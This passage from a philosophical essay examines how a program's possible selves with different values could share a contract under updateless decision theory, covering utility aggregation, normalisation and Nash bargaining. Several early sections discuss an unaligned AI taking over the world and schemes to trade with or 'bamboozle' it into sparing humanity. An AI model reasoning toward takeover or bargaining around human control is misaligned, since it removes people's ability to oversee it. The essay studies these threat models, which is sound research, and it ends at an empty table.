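Whether the contract needs this further premise depends on whether the values are nosy (they also apply to worlds where the agent has other values) or local (they don't). Suppose V is nosy and a self with V′ would promote V in its own world in return. A self with V can then justify keeping the contract by its own values, provided it still gives weight to that other world. If V is local, the self with V′ can do nothing for V, so a self with V would keep the contract only if it treated having V as one more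 observation to disregard. If V′ is local, the question hardly arises, because nothing the agent does in a world where it has V can serve V′.

### Promises to a former self

Matolcsi raises the problem in a more practical form in a post responding to Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save humanity from an AI that takes over the world. Matolcsi's plan requires that in at least some possible futures, humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims. People in those futures would run many simulations of civilisations about to build superintelligent AI. Whenever an AI took over inside a simulation and left the inhabitants alone, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe.

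An AI that took over in reality couldn't tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it would give up one planet if it were in the real world and gain ten if it were simulated. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible should therefore spare the Earth if it thought the chance that it was simulated was above one in eleven. Armstrong makes an exception for agents that might be simulations, and the plan deliberately creates that uncertainty. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes the plan as essentially an acausal trade between the outcome in which humanity succeeds and the one in which it fails.

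Under the deal, the people who survived would have to give up resources. Matolcsi wants to commit to it now because he fears for everyone he loves, but he calls this commitment "just my current self yelling at my future self". A million years after a safe outcome, he expects to feel that fear less strongly. He may even have become a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest sum of welfare and wouldn't think saving one planet was worth giving up ten.

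Dai asked why the future self would honor the contract. A child might promise that if he ever has lots of money he will spend it all on comic books and action figures, then ignore the promise as an adult. Matolcsi answered that a child who solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his future fortune would probably keep his word. Dai doubted that future people would think they owed their former selves anything. He also thought the promised share would matter more to them than to a rich adult. An extra dollar means little to someone who is already rich, partly because the best uses for money run out, but a utilitarian who values every extra planet equally has no such diminishing returns.

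Dai answers that if his future self follows something like updateless decision theory, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because of an earlier commitment. He no longer fully endorses the theory, though he prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He allows that an AI built to use the theory might never stop if the theory never gives it a reason to, but he is even more opposed to building an AI that way. A human who signs the contract today is therefore relying on a later self to agree with the reasoning, whereas a program can be sure of its later selves if it can make them updateless.

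### Insurance across outcomes

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a bargain that doesn't depend on simulations. It starts from what you believed before you knew anything about the risks of AI, when you didn't know whether your civilisation would be competent enough to survive. The inhabitants of many other planets were in the same position. You could all agree to spend at least a thousandth of your eventual resources on rescuing the civilisations that failed, as long as those civilisations would have kept the agreement if they had succeeded. The rescuers would do this by paying the AIs that had taken over.

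Soares objected that the competent civilisations could learn that they were competent by thinking a little longer. He likened an incompetent civilisation facing destruction by AI to a lifelong smoker who has "a tumor the size of a grapefruit in his throat". People don't enter a cancer insurance pool with someone like that. The smoker can plead that they would all have wanted to join before anyone checked their own throat for a tumour, but the others will correctly answer that they aren't smokers. Soares thinks such a civilisation has to rely on charity.

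Greenblatt replied that the same trouble arises when you learn how the coin landed in counterfactual mugging, and that updateless theory is supposed to solve it. The smoker should have joined the pool at age ten, before he started smoking. Greenblatt imagined a society of selfish people who each have one chance in ten of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. By promising a millionth of that fortune, a ten-year-old could buy very good health insurance in case she stayed poor. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, each winner gives up 100,000, or about 11,000 for each of the nine losers per winner. Greenblatt suggested that real people don't insure their whole income in childhood because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract people who already expect to need it.

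Greenblatt also replaced Omega's coin with the twentieth digit of pi, which Omega didn't know when it made the deal but which anyone can look up. This is the same problem as Armstrong's sum, except that Greenblatt thinks everyone should want to make the deal before looking. Soares saw a third option against a simple predictor: he would work out the digit and pay only in the counterfactual case. If Omega says that the digit is odd and he finds that it is even, he must be inside Omega's prediction, where he loses no real money by paying. An agent that used this policy on Armstrong's sum, initially giving each outcome a 50% chance, would expect 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, slightly more than the $4,950 from always paying. The policy doesn't work with a coin toss, because the agent can't work out how the coin landed.

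A more demanding predictor would reward only agents whose decisions don't depend on the digit. Soares treats this as an offer to pay you for disregarding a fact, which you should accept if the payment is worth more than the fact. A late digit of pi is worth little, but a civilisation's competence is closely connected to its ability to reason about anything, including whether the offer is good. He therefore compares the insurance pool to a contract that is void if you read the fine print.

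Greenblatt argued that the pool could consist of civilisations that seem equally competent from where we stand, and that it didn't depend on fooling anyone. He understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85%, which left humanity a 15% chance of being among the contributors. Even if controlling AI proved very hard, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of these civilisations to survive. If exactly one in a thousand did, and each gave a thousandth of its universe, every failed civilisation would receive about a millionth of a universe. Soares replied that the failures might be so correlated that hardly anyone would be left to contribute, much as a town can't insure itself against a flood that destroys every house. He also thought that the AIs might get better offers from others, and that aliens might not buy what humans wanted.

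Correlation also affects whether the lucky party exists. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* reports Soares's earlier point that a 20% chance of success needn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches of a many-worlds universe, because the 20% may only express our ignorance of facts that are the same in nearly every branch. If success depended on 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the losers, even if they traded away everything they had.

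The commenter JamesFaville replied that potential partners should go by humanity's chances according to a less informed prior, rather than by how much of a successful humanity turns out to exist. He thought it normal to trade with agents that turn out not to exist if they compensate you for the risk, as Omega does by offering $10,000 against $100. He also thought that the fine-print objection did not apply, because a superintelligent successor would carry out the trade on humanity's behalf and could disregard facts about its makers' competence without damaging its own reasoning.

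But JamesFaville saw a reason for people who want insurance to prefer partners who actually exist. Suppose one partner certainly exists and offers two planets, while another has an even chance of existing and offers twenty. A buyer who values every planet equally will choose the second, which is worth ten planets on average. Someone who needs only one planet to survive will choose the first. The people who most need insurance therefore have the strongest reason to avoid buying it from someone who may never exist.

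The three still disagreed at the end. JamesFaville guessed that if humanity had no cheaper way of surviving a takeover, some insurance trade had a 30% chance of substantially saving it. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that such schemes had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and a 20% chance on Soares's, unless the charity of others had already achieved most of what the schemes could. Soares expected other sources of help to far outweigh the payments.

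The possible selves of one program avoid much of this dispute. They all start as the same program in the same state, so none of them can join the pool already ill. A program can also usually set its values aside without reasoning any worse, so by Soares's test those values are more like a digit of pi than a civilisation's competence. The difficulty about existence is harder to avoid, because when a coin toss decides which self will exist, the other party to the contract never exists. A self that badly needs its own resources then has JamesFaville's reason to be wary of the bargain.

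## How should the possible selves' utilities be weighed against each other?

The contract's terms depend on how the program compared the possible selves' values when it chose the policy. The lollipop contract needed no such comparison because each self expected more of its own good under the contract than it could make alone. Many other policies favour one self at the expense of another. To choose between them using cousin_it's weighted sum, the program must know how much paperclip utility a unit of lollipop utility is worth, and Ngo saw no canonical way to add up different agents' utilities. Economists and philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly for different people rather than different selves.

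### Why a sum needs a common scale

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) sets out the usual way to measure utility. We assign any number to the agent's worst outcome and any higher number to its best. We then place every other outcome by finding the gamble between those two that the agent considers exactly as good. Suppose a lollipop self is indifferent between owning a small factory and a gamble with a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst. The factory then has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The self makes the same choices whichever scale we use.

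The weighted sum is more sensitive to the scale of each self's utility function. Suppose a program is about to become two copies, a lollipop self and a paperclip self, which will share 100 units of energy. A unit of energy makes three lollipops or two paperclips, and each object counts as one unit of utility. If the program thinks it is equally likely to be either copy, a unit of energy adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the sum when spent on lollipops and 0.5 × 2 = 1 when spent on paperclips, so the contract puts all the energy into lollipops. Now suppose the paperclip self's utility is multiplied by ten. That self still wants as many paperclips as possible and would accept the same gambles, but a unit of energy spent on paperclips now adds 10 to the sum, so the contract puts all the energy into paperclips.

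Counting all utilities equally doesn't settle how to weigh them, because each utility function still needs a scale, and choosing its scale is the same task as choosing its weight. Caspar Oesterheld makes this point in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which is about cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe.

Changing a self's probability has the same effect as changing its scale. Suppose each self now gets less from each further unit of energy, so that x units give it a utility of √x. Let p be the probability of being the lollipop self, and let k be the number by which we multiply the paperclip self's utility. The program maximises

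p√x + (1 − p)k√(100 − x)

With even odds and k = 1, the best split is 50 units of energy each. If the paperclip self is twice as likely as the lollipop self, the best split is 20 units for lollipops and 80 for paperclips. Doubling k at even odds gives the same split, because the split depends only on the ratio (1 − p)k/p. Somebody who sees the program split its energy 20 to 80 therefore can't tell whether it considers the paperclip self twice as likely or counts paperclip utility double. It could also consider the lollipop self four times as likely and multiply paperclip utility by eight.

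Other facts may settle the prior p. If the designer chooses between two sets of values by tossing a fair coin, p is one half, but the toss gives no information about k.

The farmer choosing between wheat and rice did not have this problem. Pettigrew pictures such an agent as having one fully informed counterpart for each possible state of the world. Her expected utility for planting wheat is also a weighted average, in this case of the utilities her dry-summer and wet-summer counterparts would assign to it, weighted by her probabilities. All her counterparts share her utility function, so their utilities are on one scale. To find out her probabilities, you could offer her a prize that she values equally in either kind of summer and see which summer she would rather bet on. With the program, you would first need a prize worth the same to a lollipop self as to a paperclip self, and you couldn't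 identify one without already having a common scale.

Some agents need to fix the zero of each scale as well as the size of its units. If a fair coin decides which self will exist, adding 100 to every outcome for the paperclip self adds 50 to the expected utility of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But L. A. Paul's would-be parent is choosing which later self will exist. Adding 100 to every outcome for the self who has a child would raise only the utility of having one. She must therefore compare how well off the two later selves would be, and not just how much each would gain or lose from a change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call the first a level comparison and the second a unit comparison.

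### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up utilities, the first of which is a theorem. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies a version of it to agents that cannot affect each other but whose choices are evidence about each other's choices. Suppose that each party has a utility function over gambles, and so does the compromise between them. Suppose also that the compromise ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever every party does. Then the compromise maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights.

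This supports the form of cousin_it's proposal but doesn't determine the weights. The theorem even lets one party have all the weight. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function already has a meaning.

In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer behind a veil of ignorance has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Rawls also used a veil of ignorance about fifteen years later, but his parties choose what is best for the worst-off. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts Harsanyi's rule, which treats everyone equally before they learn their positions, with Rawls's, which guards against extreme deprivation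 afterwards. It also reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept either rule.

Rawls's rule, if applied to utilities, needs a common scale just as Harsanyi's does. In the example with 100 units of energy, if the lollipop self's utility is √x and the paperclip self's is √(100 − x), both rules split the energy equally. Doubling the paperclip self's utility doesn't affect either self's choices, but it changes the split under both rules. Harsanyi's rule now gives 20 units to lollipops and 80 to paperclips, because energy spent on paperclips produces more utility than before. Rawls's rule gives 80 to lollipops and 20 to paperclips, because the paperclip self now needs less energy to be as well off as the lollipop self.

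Rawls himself compared people's shares of "primary goods" rather than their overall utilities. Primary goods are things people want whatever their plans in life, such as income and liberty. On that approach, the program would give each self 50 units of energy, however their utilities were scaled. This works only if energy is about equally useful to both selves. A self that wanted something energy couldn't help produce would gain nothing from its half.

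Rawls's rule also ignores how likely each possible self is to exist, a problem that doesn't arise for his own parties. The program must put the worst-off self first even if that self has only a one-in-a-million chance of existing. Harsanyi's rule is easier to adapt, because the program can replace the observer's equal chances with its own prior, which gives cousin_it's weighted sum.

The economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's use of the independence axiom for judgements about society. Roughly, under this axiom, mixing the same further possibility into two gambles shouldn't change which one you prefer. As *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts, Harsanyi replied that acting for others calls for higher standards of rationality than acting for oneself, and Sen denied that the axiom was such a standard. The paper also objects that Harsanyi's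 assumptions prevent society from being more averse to risk than its members are. For the same reason, a program that adopts Harsanyi's weighted sum can't be more cautious about its values than each self is about its own affairs. When one unit of energy made three lollipops or two paperclips, it put all the energy into lollipops and left the paperclip self with nothing.

The weights can also depend on how many selves exist in each possible world. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, consider parties behind a veil who don't know which generation they belong to. The parties treat their choice of principles as evidence about what happens in society, not as a cause of it. Given some further assumptions, they will value each outcome by the average welfare of the people who exist in it and maximise the expected value of that average. Suppose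 a fair coin creates one lollipop self on heads and nine paperclip selves on tails. Under this rule, lollipop and paperclip values each get half the weight. If each of the ten possible selves counted equally, paperclip values would get nine-tenths.

Gustafsson and Mogensen also discuss the difficulty that giving merely possible people a say seems to let them design rules they will never live under. In addition, they doubt that anyone can compare existing with never existing. This second difficulty applies to the would-be parent but not to the program waiting for its coin toss, because the program's policy has no influence on which self will exist.

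### Broome's objection

Harsanyi's observer must be able to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's place. In Pettigrew's illustration, Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well. She ranks pairs of an outcome and a friend, such as being Ben with a new job or being Camille with a long holiday, and considers gambles between such pairs. The ordinary method of measuring utility then puts both friends' utilities on one scale.

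Philosophers call Aneri's rankings extended preferences. They can serve as a neutral scale only if other people's extended preferences agree with hers, and Harsanyi argued that everyone's do. People's preferences differ because of causes such as genes and upbringing, and he thought the disagreement disappears if we include those causes in the description of the lives we compare.

John Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what produces someone's preferences with what the preferences are about. Take a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. If c is her comfort, e her excitement and t her age, two different functions represent her preferences equally well:

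U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

Suppose c is 100 and e is 10, and use logarithms to base 10. At age 20, U is 1.2 and V is 6. At 50, U is 1.5 and V is 3. She seems better off at 50 according to U and at 20 according to V. Yet at any age, the two functions rank every combination of comfort and excitement in the same order. V is U multiplied by 5 at age 20 and by 2 at age 50. We can't infer from either function which age she would prefer to be, because age appears in them only as a cause of her preferences.

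Broome also gives a counterexample to the claim that everyone's extended preferences agree. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects the adviser to prefer her own life and values. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care about knowledge as he does now, but his preference depends on what he cares about now. Greaves and Lederman agree that adding the causes to the description doesn't remove the disagreement. Their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, finds that combining different people's extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of combining individual rankings into one. It recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals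 rank those two.

The coin that gives the program its values is a cause of preference in Broome's sense. The program can describe one possible life as "wanting lollipops because the coin landed heads" and the other as "wanting paperclips because it landed tails", but it still has no reason to rank one above the other. Broome could consult his own values when he compared himself with the adviser, but the program has no values and therefore no extended preferences, so Harsanyi's method can't give it a scale.

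An agent with earlier preferences, such as Ngo's U′, can make the comparison, but only from its own point of view. The philosopher Voorhoeve argues that if we judge a change in someone's preferences by her present extended preferences, we disregard how she would see her own interests after the change. He suggests instead measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different conceptions of welfare recognise as valuable. But lollipop-makers and paperclip-makers might agree on very few such goods.

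Broome is sure that we can compare people's well-being, but he thinks the comparison must be based on something other than preferences. A hedonist, for instance, could compare how much pleasure two selves feel. The would-be parent could use that comparison, but a program that makes paperclips and feels nothing could not.

### Normalising the utility functions

Perhaps the program could rescale every utility function by the same mechanical rule. Range normalisation gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Variance normalisation instead rescales each function so that its utilities are equally spread out, usually by dividing them by their standard deviation. In the following example, the program must choose one of four outcomes:

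| Outcome | Lollipop self | Paperclip self |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both selves' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so under range normalisation A, B and C tie with a total of 1. For variance normalisation, if the four outcomes are equally likely, the lollipop self's utility has a mean of 1/4, a variance of 3/16 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The paperclip self's utility has a mean of 1/2, a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each utility by its standard deviation gives A a score of 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 and B and C a score of 1/0.5 = 2, so the contract chooses A.

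Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue for equal variance by imagining that people submit utility functions as votes. As Treutlein reports, they show that under strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variance gives everyone the same voting power, meaning the same chance of changing which option wins.

However, the variance depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose that A comes in three versions, with red, green or blue lollipop wrappers, and that neither self cares about the colour. If we treat the six outcomes we now have as equally likely, the lollipop self's standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the paperclip self's falls to about 0.47. The three versions of A score 2, and B and C score about 2.1, so the contract chooses B or C. To use this rule, the program needs a principled way to assign probabilities to outcomes before it has chosen a policy.

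The wrappers make no difference to range normalisation, but it depends entirely on the highest and lowest utilities. Pettigrew describes Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each new worst life gets a utility of 0 and raises the utility of everything above it, so his lemon ice cream appears to be worth more and more to him. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful outcomes, which makes everything else appear to be worth less. Oesterheld adds that an unbounded utility function has no range to normalise. He also describes an agent that cares overwhelmingly about one state of the world that it can hardly ever bring about. Its utility is nearly always close to 0, so maximising the sum will usually favour a partner that only divides the world into good states and bad ones.

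Treutlein has a more general objection to normalising, which is that it can leave a party worse off than having no compromise at all. In his example, each of two players chooses between two actions:

| | First player's utility | Second player's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both serve themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first switches | −1 | 3 |
| Only the second switches | −3 | −1 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 |

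The first player loses 1 by switching, and the second gains 3. The second player has nothing to offer in return, because her own switch harms them both. Both utility functions have a range of 4 and, if the four outcomes are equally likely, a variance of 2.5. Normalising by either leaves their relative size unchanged, so both methods favour the outcome where only the first player switches. This leaves the first player at −1 instead of 0, and Treutlein expects a rational player to refuse. He thinks similar problems may affect every method that doesn't choose the compromise outcome directly.

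The objection is strongest when the parties are separate agents who can stay out. A program with an even chance of becoming either player might welcome the same outcome, since its expected utility is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1. This calculation assumes that the two players' utilities are on the same scale, and their equal variances are no evidence of that.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose an outcome without a common scale. It starts from a disagreement point, the utilities d₁ and d₂ that the parties would have if they made no agreement. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below this point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

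(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

If we multiply the first party's utility by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to a party's utility also makes no difference, because it raises u and d equally.

If the lollipop and paperclip selves would each end up with no energy without an agreement, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 units, even if we double the paperclip self's utility. Now suppose they would fight instead, leaving the lollipop self with 4 units and the paperclip self with 25, and wasting the rest. Their disagreement utilities are then √4 = 2 and √25 = 5. The product of their gains is largest, at (6 − 2) × (8 − 5) = 12, when the lollipop self gets 36 units and the paperclip self gets 64. The Nash solution thus gives more to a self that would do better without a contract.

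The result still maximises a weighted sum of the selves' utilities. On the original scale, weights of 3 for the lollipop self and 4 for the paperclip self also give 36 and 64. The bargaining rule determines the outcome first, and the weights follow from it.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because it follows from a few plausible conditions. The agreement should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it, and no other outcome should be better for one party without being worse for another. The result shouldn't depend on the scales used to measure the parties' utilities or on the order in which the parties are listed. Removing outcomes that the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result either. He also thinks the solution could serve as a focal point for distant agents who need to settle on the same compromise without communicating. Possible selves of one program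 don't need a focal point, because the program chooses for all of them.

But they do need a disagreement point, and it is often unclear what theirs would be. Treutlein has a similar difficulty, since his agents never bargain. He considers using the outcome in which everyone pursues only their own goals. He also considers a "threat point", where the parties choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions, but he shows that this can lead to agreements that are worse than none. Copies that already have different values could each pursue their own goals without a contract. But if the program must divide its energy between a lollipop factory and a paperclip factory before the coin toss, no lollipop or paperclip self exists yet. Neither has a fallback, so somebody has to stipulate one.

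The factory case also shows a drawback of ignoring scale. If the values are local and the lollipop self exists with probability p, its expected utility is p√x. The rule treats p as a change of scale, so p doesn't affect the result. If the fallback is nothing for both selves, the program divides its energy equally between the factories even if it is 99% certain to want paperclips.

One remedy is a version of the Nash solution that raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying them together. If the program uses its probabilities as the powers, it divides the energy in proportion to them, so a self with a one-third chance of existing gets a third of it. Demski's *Geometric UDT* combines Nash bargaining with updateless choice.

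Using probabilities as powers also keeps the split from depending on how we count selves. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players divide a surplus of 1. The first two have the same utility function, so they benefit equally from whatever goes to their shared goal. The Nash solution gives that goal two-thirds of the surplus. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which picks the best outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, gives it only half. Treutlein thinks two players should count for more than one, and so considers this a reason to prefer Nash. This extra weight is less attractive for possible selves, because we could count one lollipop self as two by distinguishing two ways of coming to want lollipops. With probabilities as powers, the two would share the original self's probability, so the split would stay the same.

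The timing of the bargain matters as well. Oesterheld suggests that a fair compromise should give everyone the same expected gain, although he recognises that comparing gains again requires a common scale. In his example, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One of them values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can keep some cake or send the other agent 20% more. Suppose that the flavours are equally likely, that each agent can keep 1 unit or send 1.2, and that a unit of cake is worth 2 in an agent's favourite flavour and 1 in the other:

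| Arrangement | Utility if the flavour is your favourite | Utility if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights, set before they learn the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Weights set after they learn the flavour | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With equal weights, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more. If the agents wait until they learn that the flavour is vanilla, equal weights no longer look fair to the one who prefers strawberry. Variance normalisation would then count that agent's utility double, and each would send cake to the other. Both agents do best on average if they set the weights in advance and keep to them, even though one will end up with less than if they had never cooperated. Treutlein's condition that nobody should lose must therefore apply to what the selves expect before they learn the facts.

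### One person whose values will change

Pettigrew writes about people, starting from his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child. In one example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She currently values following her own direction too much to suit police work, but she knows that the work would probably change this. Pettigrew gives each possible outcome a utility equal to a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves in that outcome would assign to it. Because her choice affects which future self will exist, the selves' utility scales must share both a zero and a unit.

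He first considers fixing the scale by things whose value to Aneri stays the same, as the philosopher Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories. Aneri likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever, so it seems her old and new selves could give it the same utility. But utilities belong to complete outcomes, which include her career as well as the ice cream. Once she is a police officer, she would value the outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream and is a police officer more than she does now.

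Pettigrew's own answer is to put the selves' utilities on a common scale by comparing differences in utility. Suppose an agent now assigns a utility of 6 to being a police officer and eating chocolate ice cream, and 5 to being a police officer and eating vanilla. Later, as a police officer, she judges that the value of the first outcome has risen for her by as much as the old difference between the two. Her new utility for it must then be 7 on the old scale. With a second judgement of this kind about another outcome, she can fix both the zero and the units of her new scale. She only has to compare differences in the strength of her desires, not measure their absolute strength.

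To do this, Aneri must know both her old and her new values. L. A. Paul doubts that people can put themselves in the place of a much-changed later self, so before she chooses, Aneri may have to guess that self's judgments. She does have an advantage over the program, because the police officer and the conservation officer she might become would each remember the same earlier Aneri, though they will never both exist. If each can match her utilities to the earlier Aneri's, all three sets of utilities are on one scale.

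Putting the selves' utilities on a common scale doesn't determine how much each self should count. Pettigrew treats this as a separate question, which includes whether abandoned values still deserve any weight. One of his characters wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and she gets offers to do both on the same day. Probabilities can provide weights for selves that may or may not exist, but her past self certainly existed, so its probability doesn't settle how much weight it should get.

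The program has no values before its coin toss, so its later selves have nothing to match theirs to. Its designer could give it some initial values or set how many lollipops are worth a paperclip. Either would make the weighted sum well defined, but the terms of the contract would then depend partly on what the designer happened to choose.

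## Would the contract favour values that are cheap to satisfy?

Suppose the designer does set a scale, by counting each lollipop and each paperclip as one unit of utility. The program can now calculate its weighted sum. But if a unit of energy makes ten lollipops or one paperclip, and the program is equally likely to become either self, energy used for lollipops adds ten times as much to the sum. A program that maximises the sum therefore has a reason to favour values like the lollipop ones, which gain a lot of utility from each unit of resources.

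### Puppies and rainbows

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski gives an example in which some people are about to build a superintelligent machine. They have narrowed human values down to two possibilities that they consider equally likely, puppies and rainbows. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If humans value puppies, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine can observe enough about humans to tell which possibility is true.

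Demski wants to know whether an updateless machine can learn what people value, given that it never revises its prior. In the first version of the example, it can:

| Policy | Rainbow world (50%) | Puppy world (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
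| Make rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is to find out what humans value and then make it, much as the farmer's best policy was to wait for the forecast. This holds even though rainbows take fewer resources to make, because they are worthless in puppy world. Even if filling the universe with puppies were worth only 1, this policy would score 50.5, while always making rainbows would score 50.

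These values are local. In the second version they are nosy, so someone who values rainbows wants them just as much in puppy world as in rainbow world. Each set of values now counts what the machine would make in both worlds:

| Policy | Utility if humans value rainbows | Utility if humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 | 100 |
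| Make puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is now to make rainbows everywhere, even after the machine has seen that humans value puppies. The bottom two rows have the same score because nosy values depend only on how many puppies or rainbows there are across both worlds, not on which world contains them. A machine that always gave people the wrong thing would therefore do as well as one that always gave them the right thing.

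Always making rainbows beats matching the world even if only the rainbow values are nosy. With local puppy values, always making rainbows still scores 100 and matching the world still scores 95. If the puppy values are nosy and the rainbow values are local, matching the world is best again.

The rainbow values needn't be completely nosy either. Suppose that, under those values, rainbows in puppy world are worth a fraction n of what they are worth in rainbow world. In puppy world, making rainbows adds 0.5 × 100n to the expected utility and making puppies adds 0.5 × 90, so the machine makes rainbows if n is above 0.9. If rainbows were ten times as easy to make as puppies, the threshold would be 0.1. The easier a set of values is to satisfy, the less nosy it has to be to determine what the machine makes in a world where nobody holds it.

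In an earlier forum discussion, one participant thought that nosiness might partly limit itself, because values that put more weight on other worlds would put less on their own. Suppose each set of values has a fixed amount of weight and puts a share m of it on the other world. In puppy world, the machine then compares 100m for rainbows with 90(1 − m) for puppies. It makes rainbows in both worlds only if m is between about 47% and 53%. Above that range, each set of values puts so much weight on the other world that the best policy is to make puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world. This limit does little to restrain values that are very easy to satisfy. If the machine could make ten times as many rainbows as puppies with the same resources, it would make rainbows in both worlds for any m between about 9% and 91%.

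### How values can be nosy

Demski credits the forum contributor Diffractor with discovering nosy values and coming up with the name "nosy neighbors". In *Geometric UDT* he calls local values "nice neighbors". A commenter disliked this name because a nice neighbour in this sense doesn't care if everybody nearby is being tortured.

It isn't obvious that nosy values make sense, because a utility function scores a world by what is true in that world. Demski's puppy function, for example, could count the puppies across all locations. If the machine uses this function only when humans value puppies, how could it give any weight to puppies in rainbow world?

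Demski answers that one world can contain facts about another. Someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, and a utility function could count the puppies in the simulation. The machine's policy affects that count, because the simulated machine follows the same policy as the real one.

A physical simulation isn't necessary, because if mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains a description of both worlds, or at least a good approximation. Demski mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Anyone who cares which patterns those rules produce in the abstract, and not only on an actual screen, has nosy values. He calls such facts "windows to other worlds". A person can care about them without believing that other worlds exist, or even that there is a definite answer to what would have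 happened in them.

An agent's beliefs can also make it behave as if its values were nosy. Suppose the machine in puppy world believes that Omega simulates rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what Omega sees there. The machine then has a reason to care what it would do in rainbow world, even if it values only the puppies around it.

The forum discussion about nosiness also covered whether nosy values are rational. One participant imagined a woman who thanks Zeus for telling her that cows have feelings, but says that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had told her they felt nothing. He found this too irrational to be worth modelling. Another participant replied that if you looked into a mathematical universe where torture was considered good, you might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to flip the sign of some agent's utility function there. The first participant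 then offered a more sensible version of the cow example, in which a computer might have made a mistake about the cows. But the woman in that version has local values and is only unsure which world she is in.

I think the torture example is the better guide to human values. Tastes tend to be local, so someone who likes coffee doesn't want to force it on the person she would have been if she had preferred tea. But moral convictions tend to be nosy. Someone who thinks torture is wrong doesn't usually think it would have been fine if she had grown up approving of it. Demski also thinks human values may well be nosy, so he is unwilling to give nosy values a probability of zero.

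A participant in the same discussion pointed out a practical danger in designing a machine to learn values. Judged by the prior, what happens in each world should serve a mixture of all the utility functions that depend on that world, including those that turned out to be wrong. Suppose a designer is 99% sure that people have local puppy values, for which a universe of puppies is worth 90, and leaves a 1% chance that they have nosy confetti values, for which a universe of confetti is worth 10,000. In puppy world, making puppies adds 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 to the expected utility and making confetti adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the machine will make confetti even though it knows by then that people want puppies.

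### When one good is cheap everywhere

When the possible selves coexist in one world, local values don't stop the contract from favouring the values that are easiest to satisfy. Suppose a program becomes two copies, one that values lollipops and one that values paperclips. Each copy has one unit of energy, which can make ten lollipops or one paperclip wherever it is used. Both copies care about everything in their shared world, so each cares what the other makes.

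| | Lollipop self | Paperclip self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
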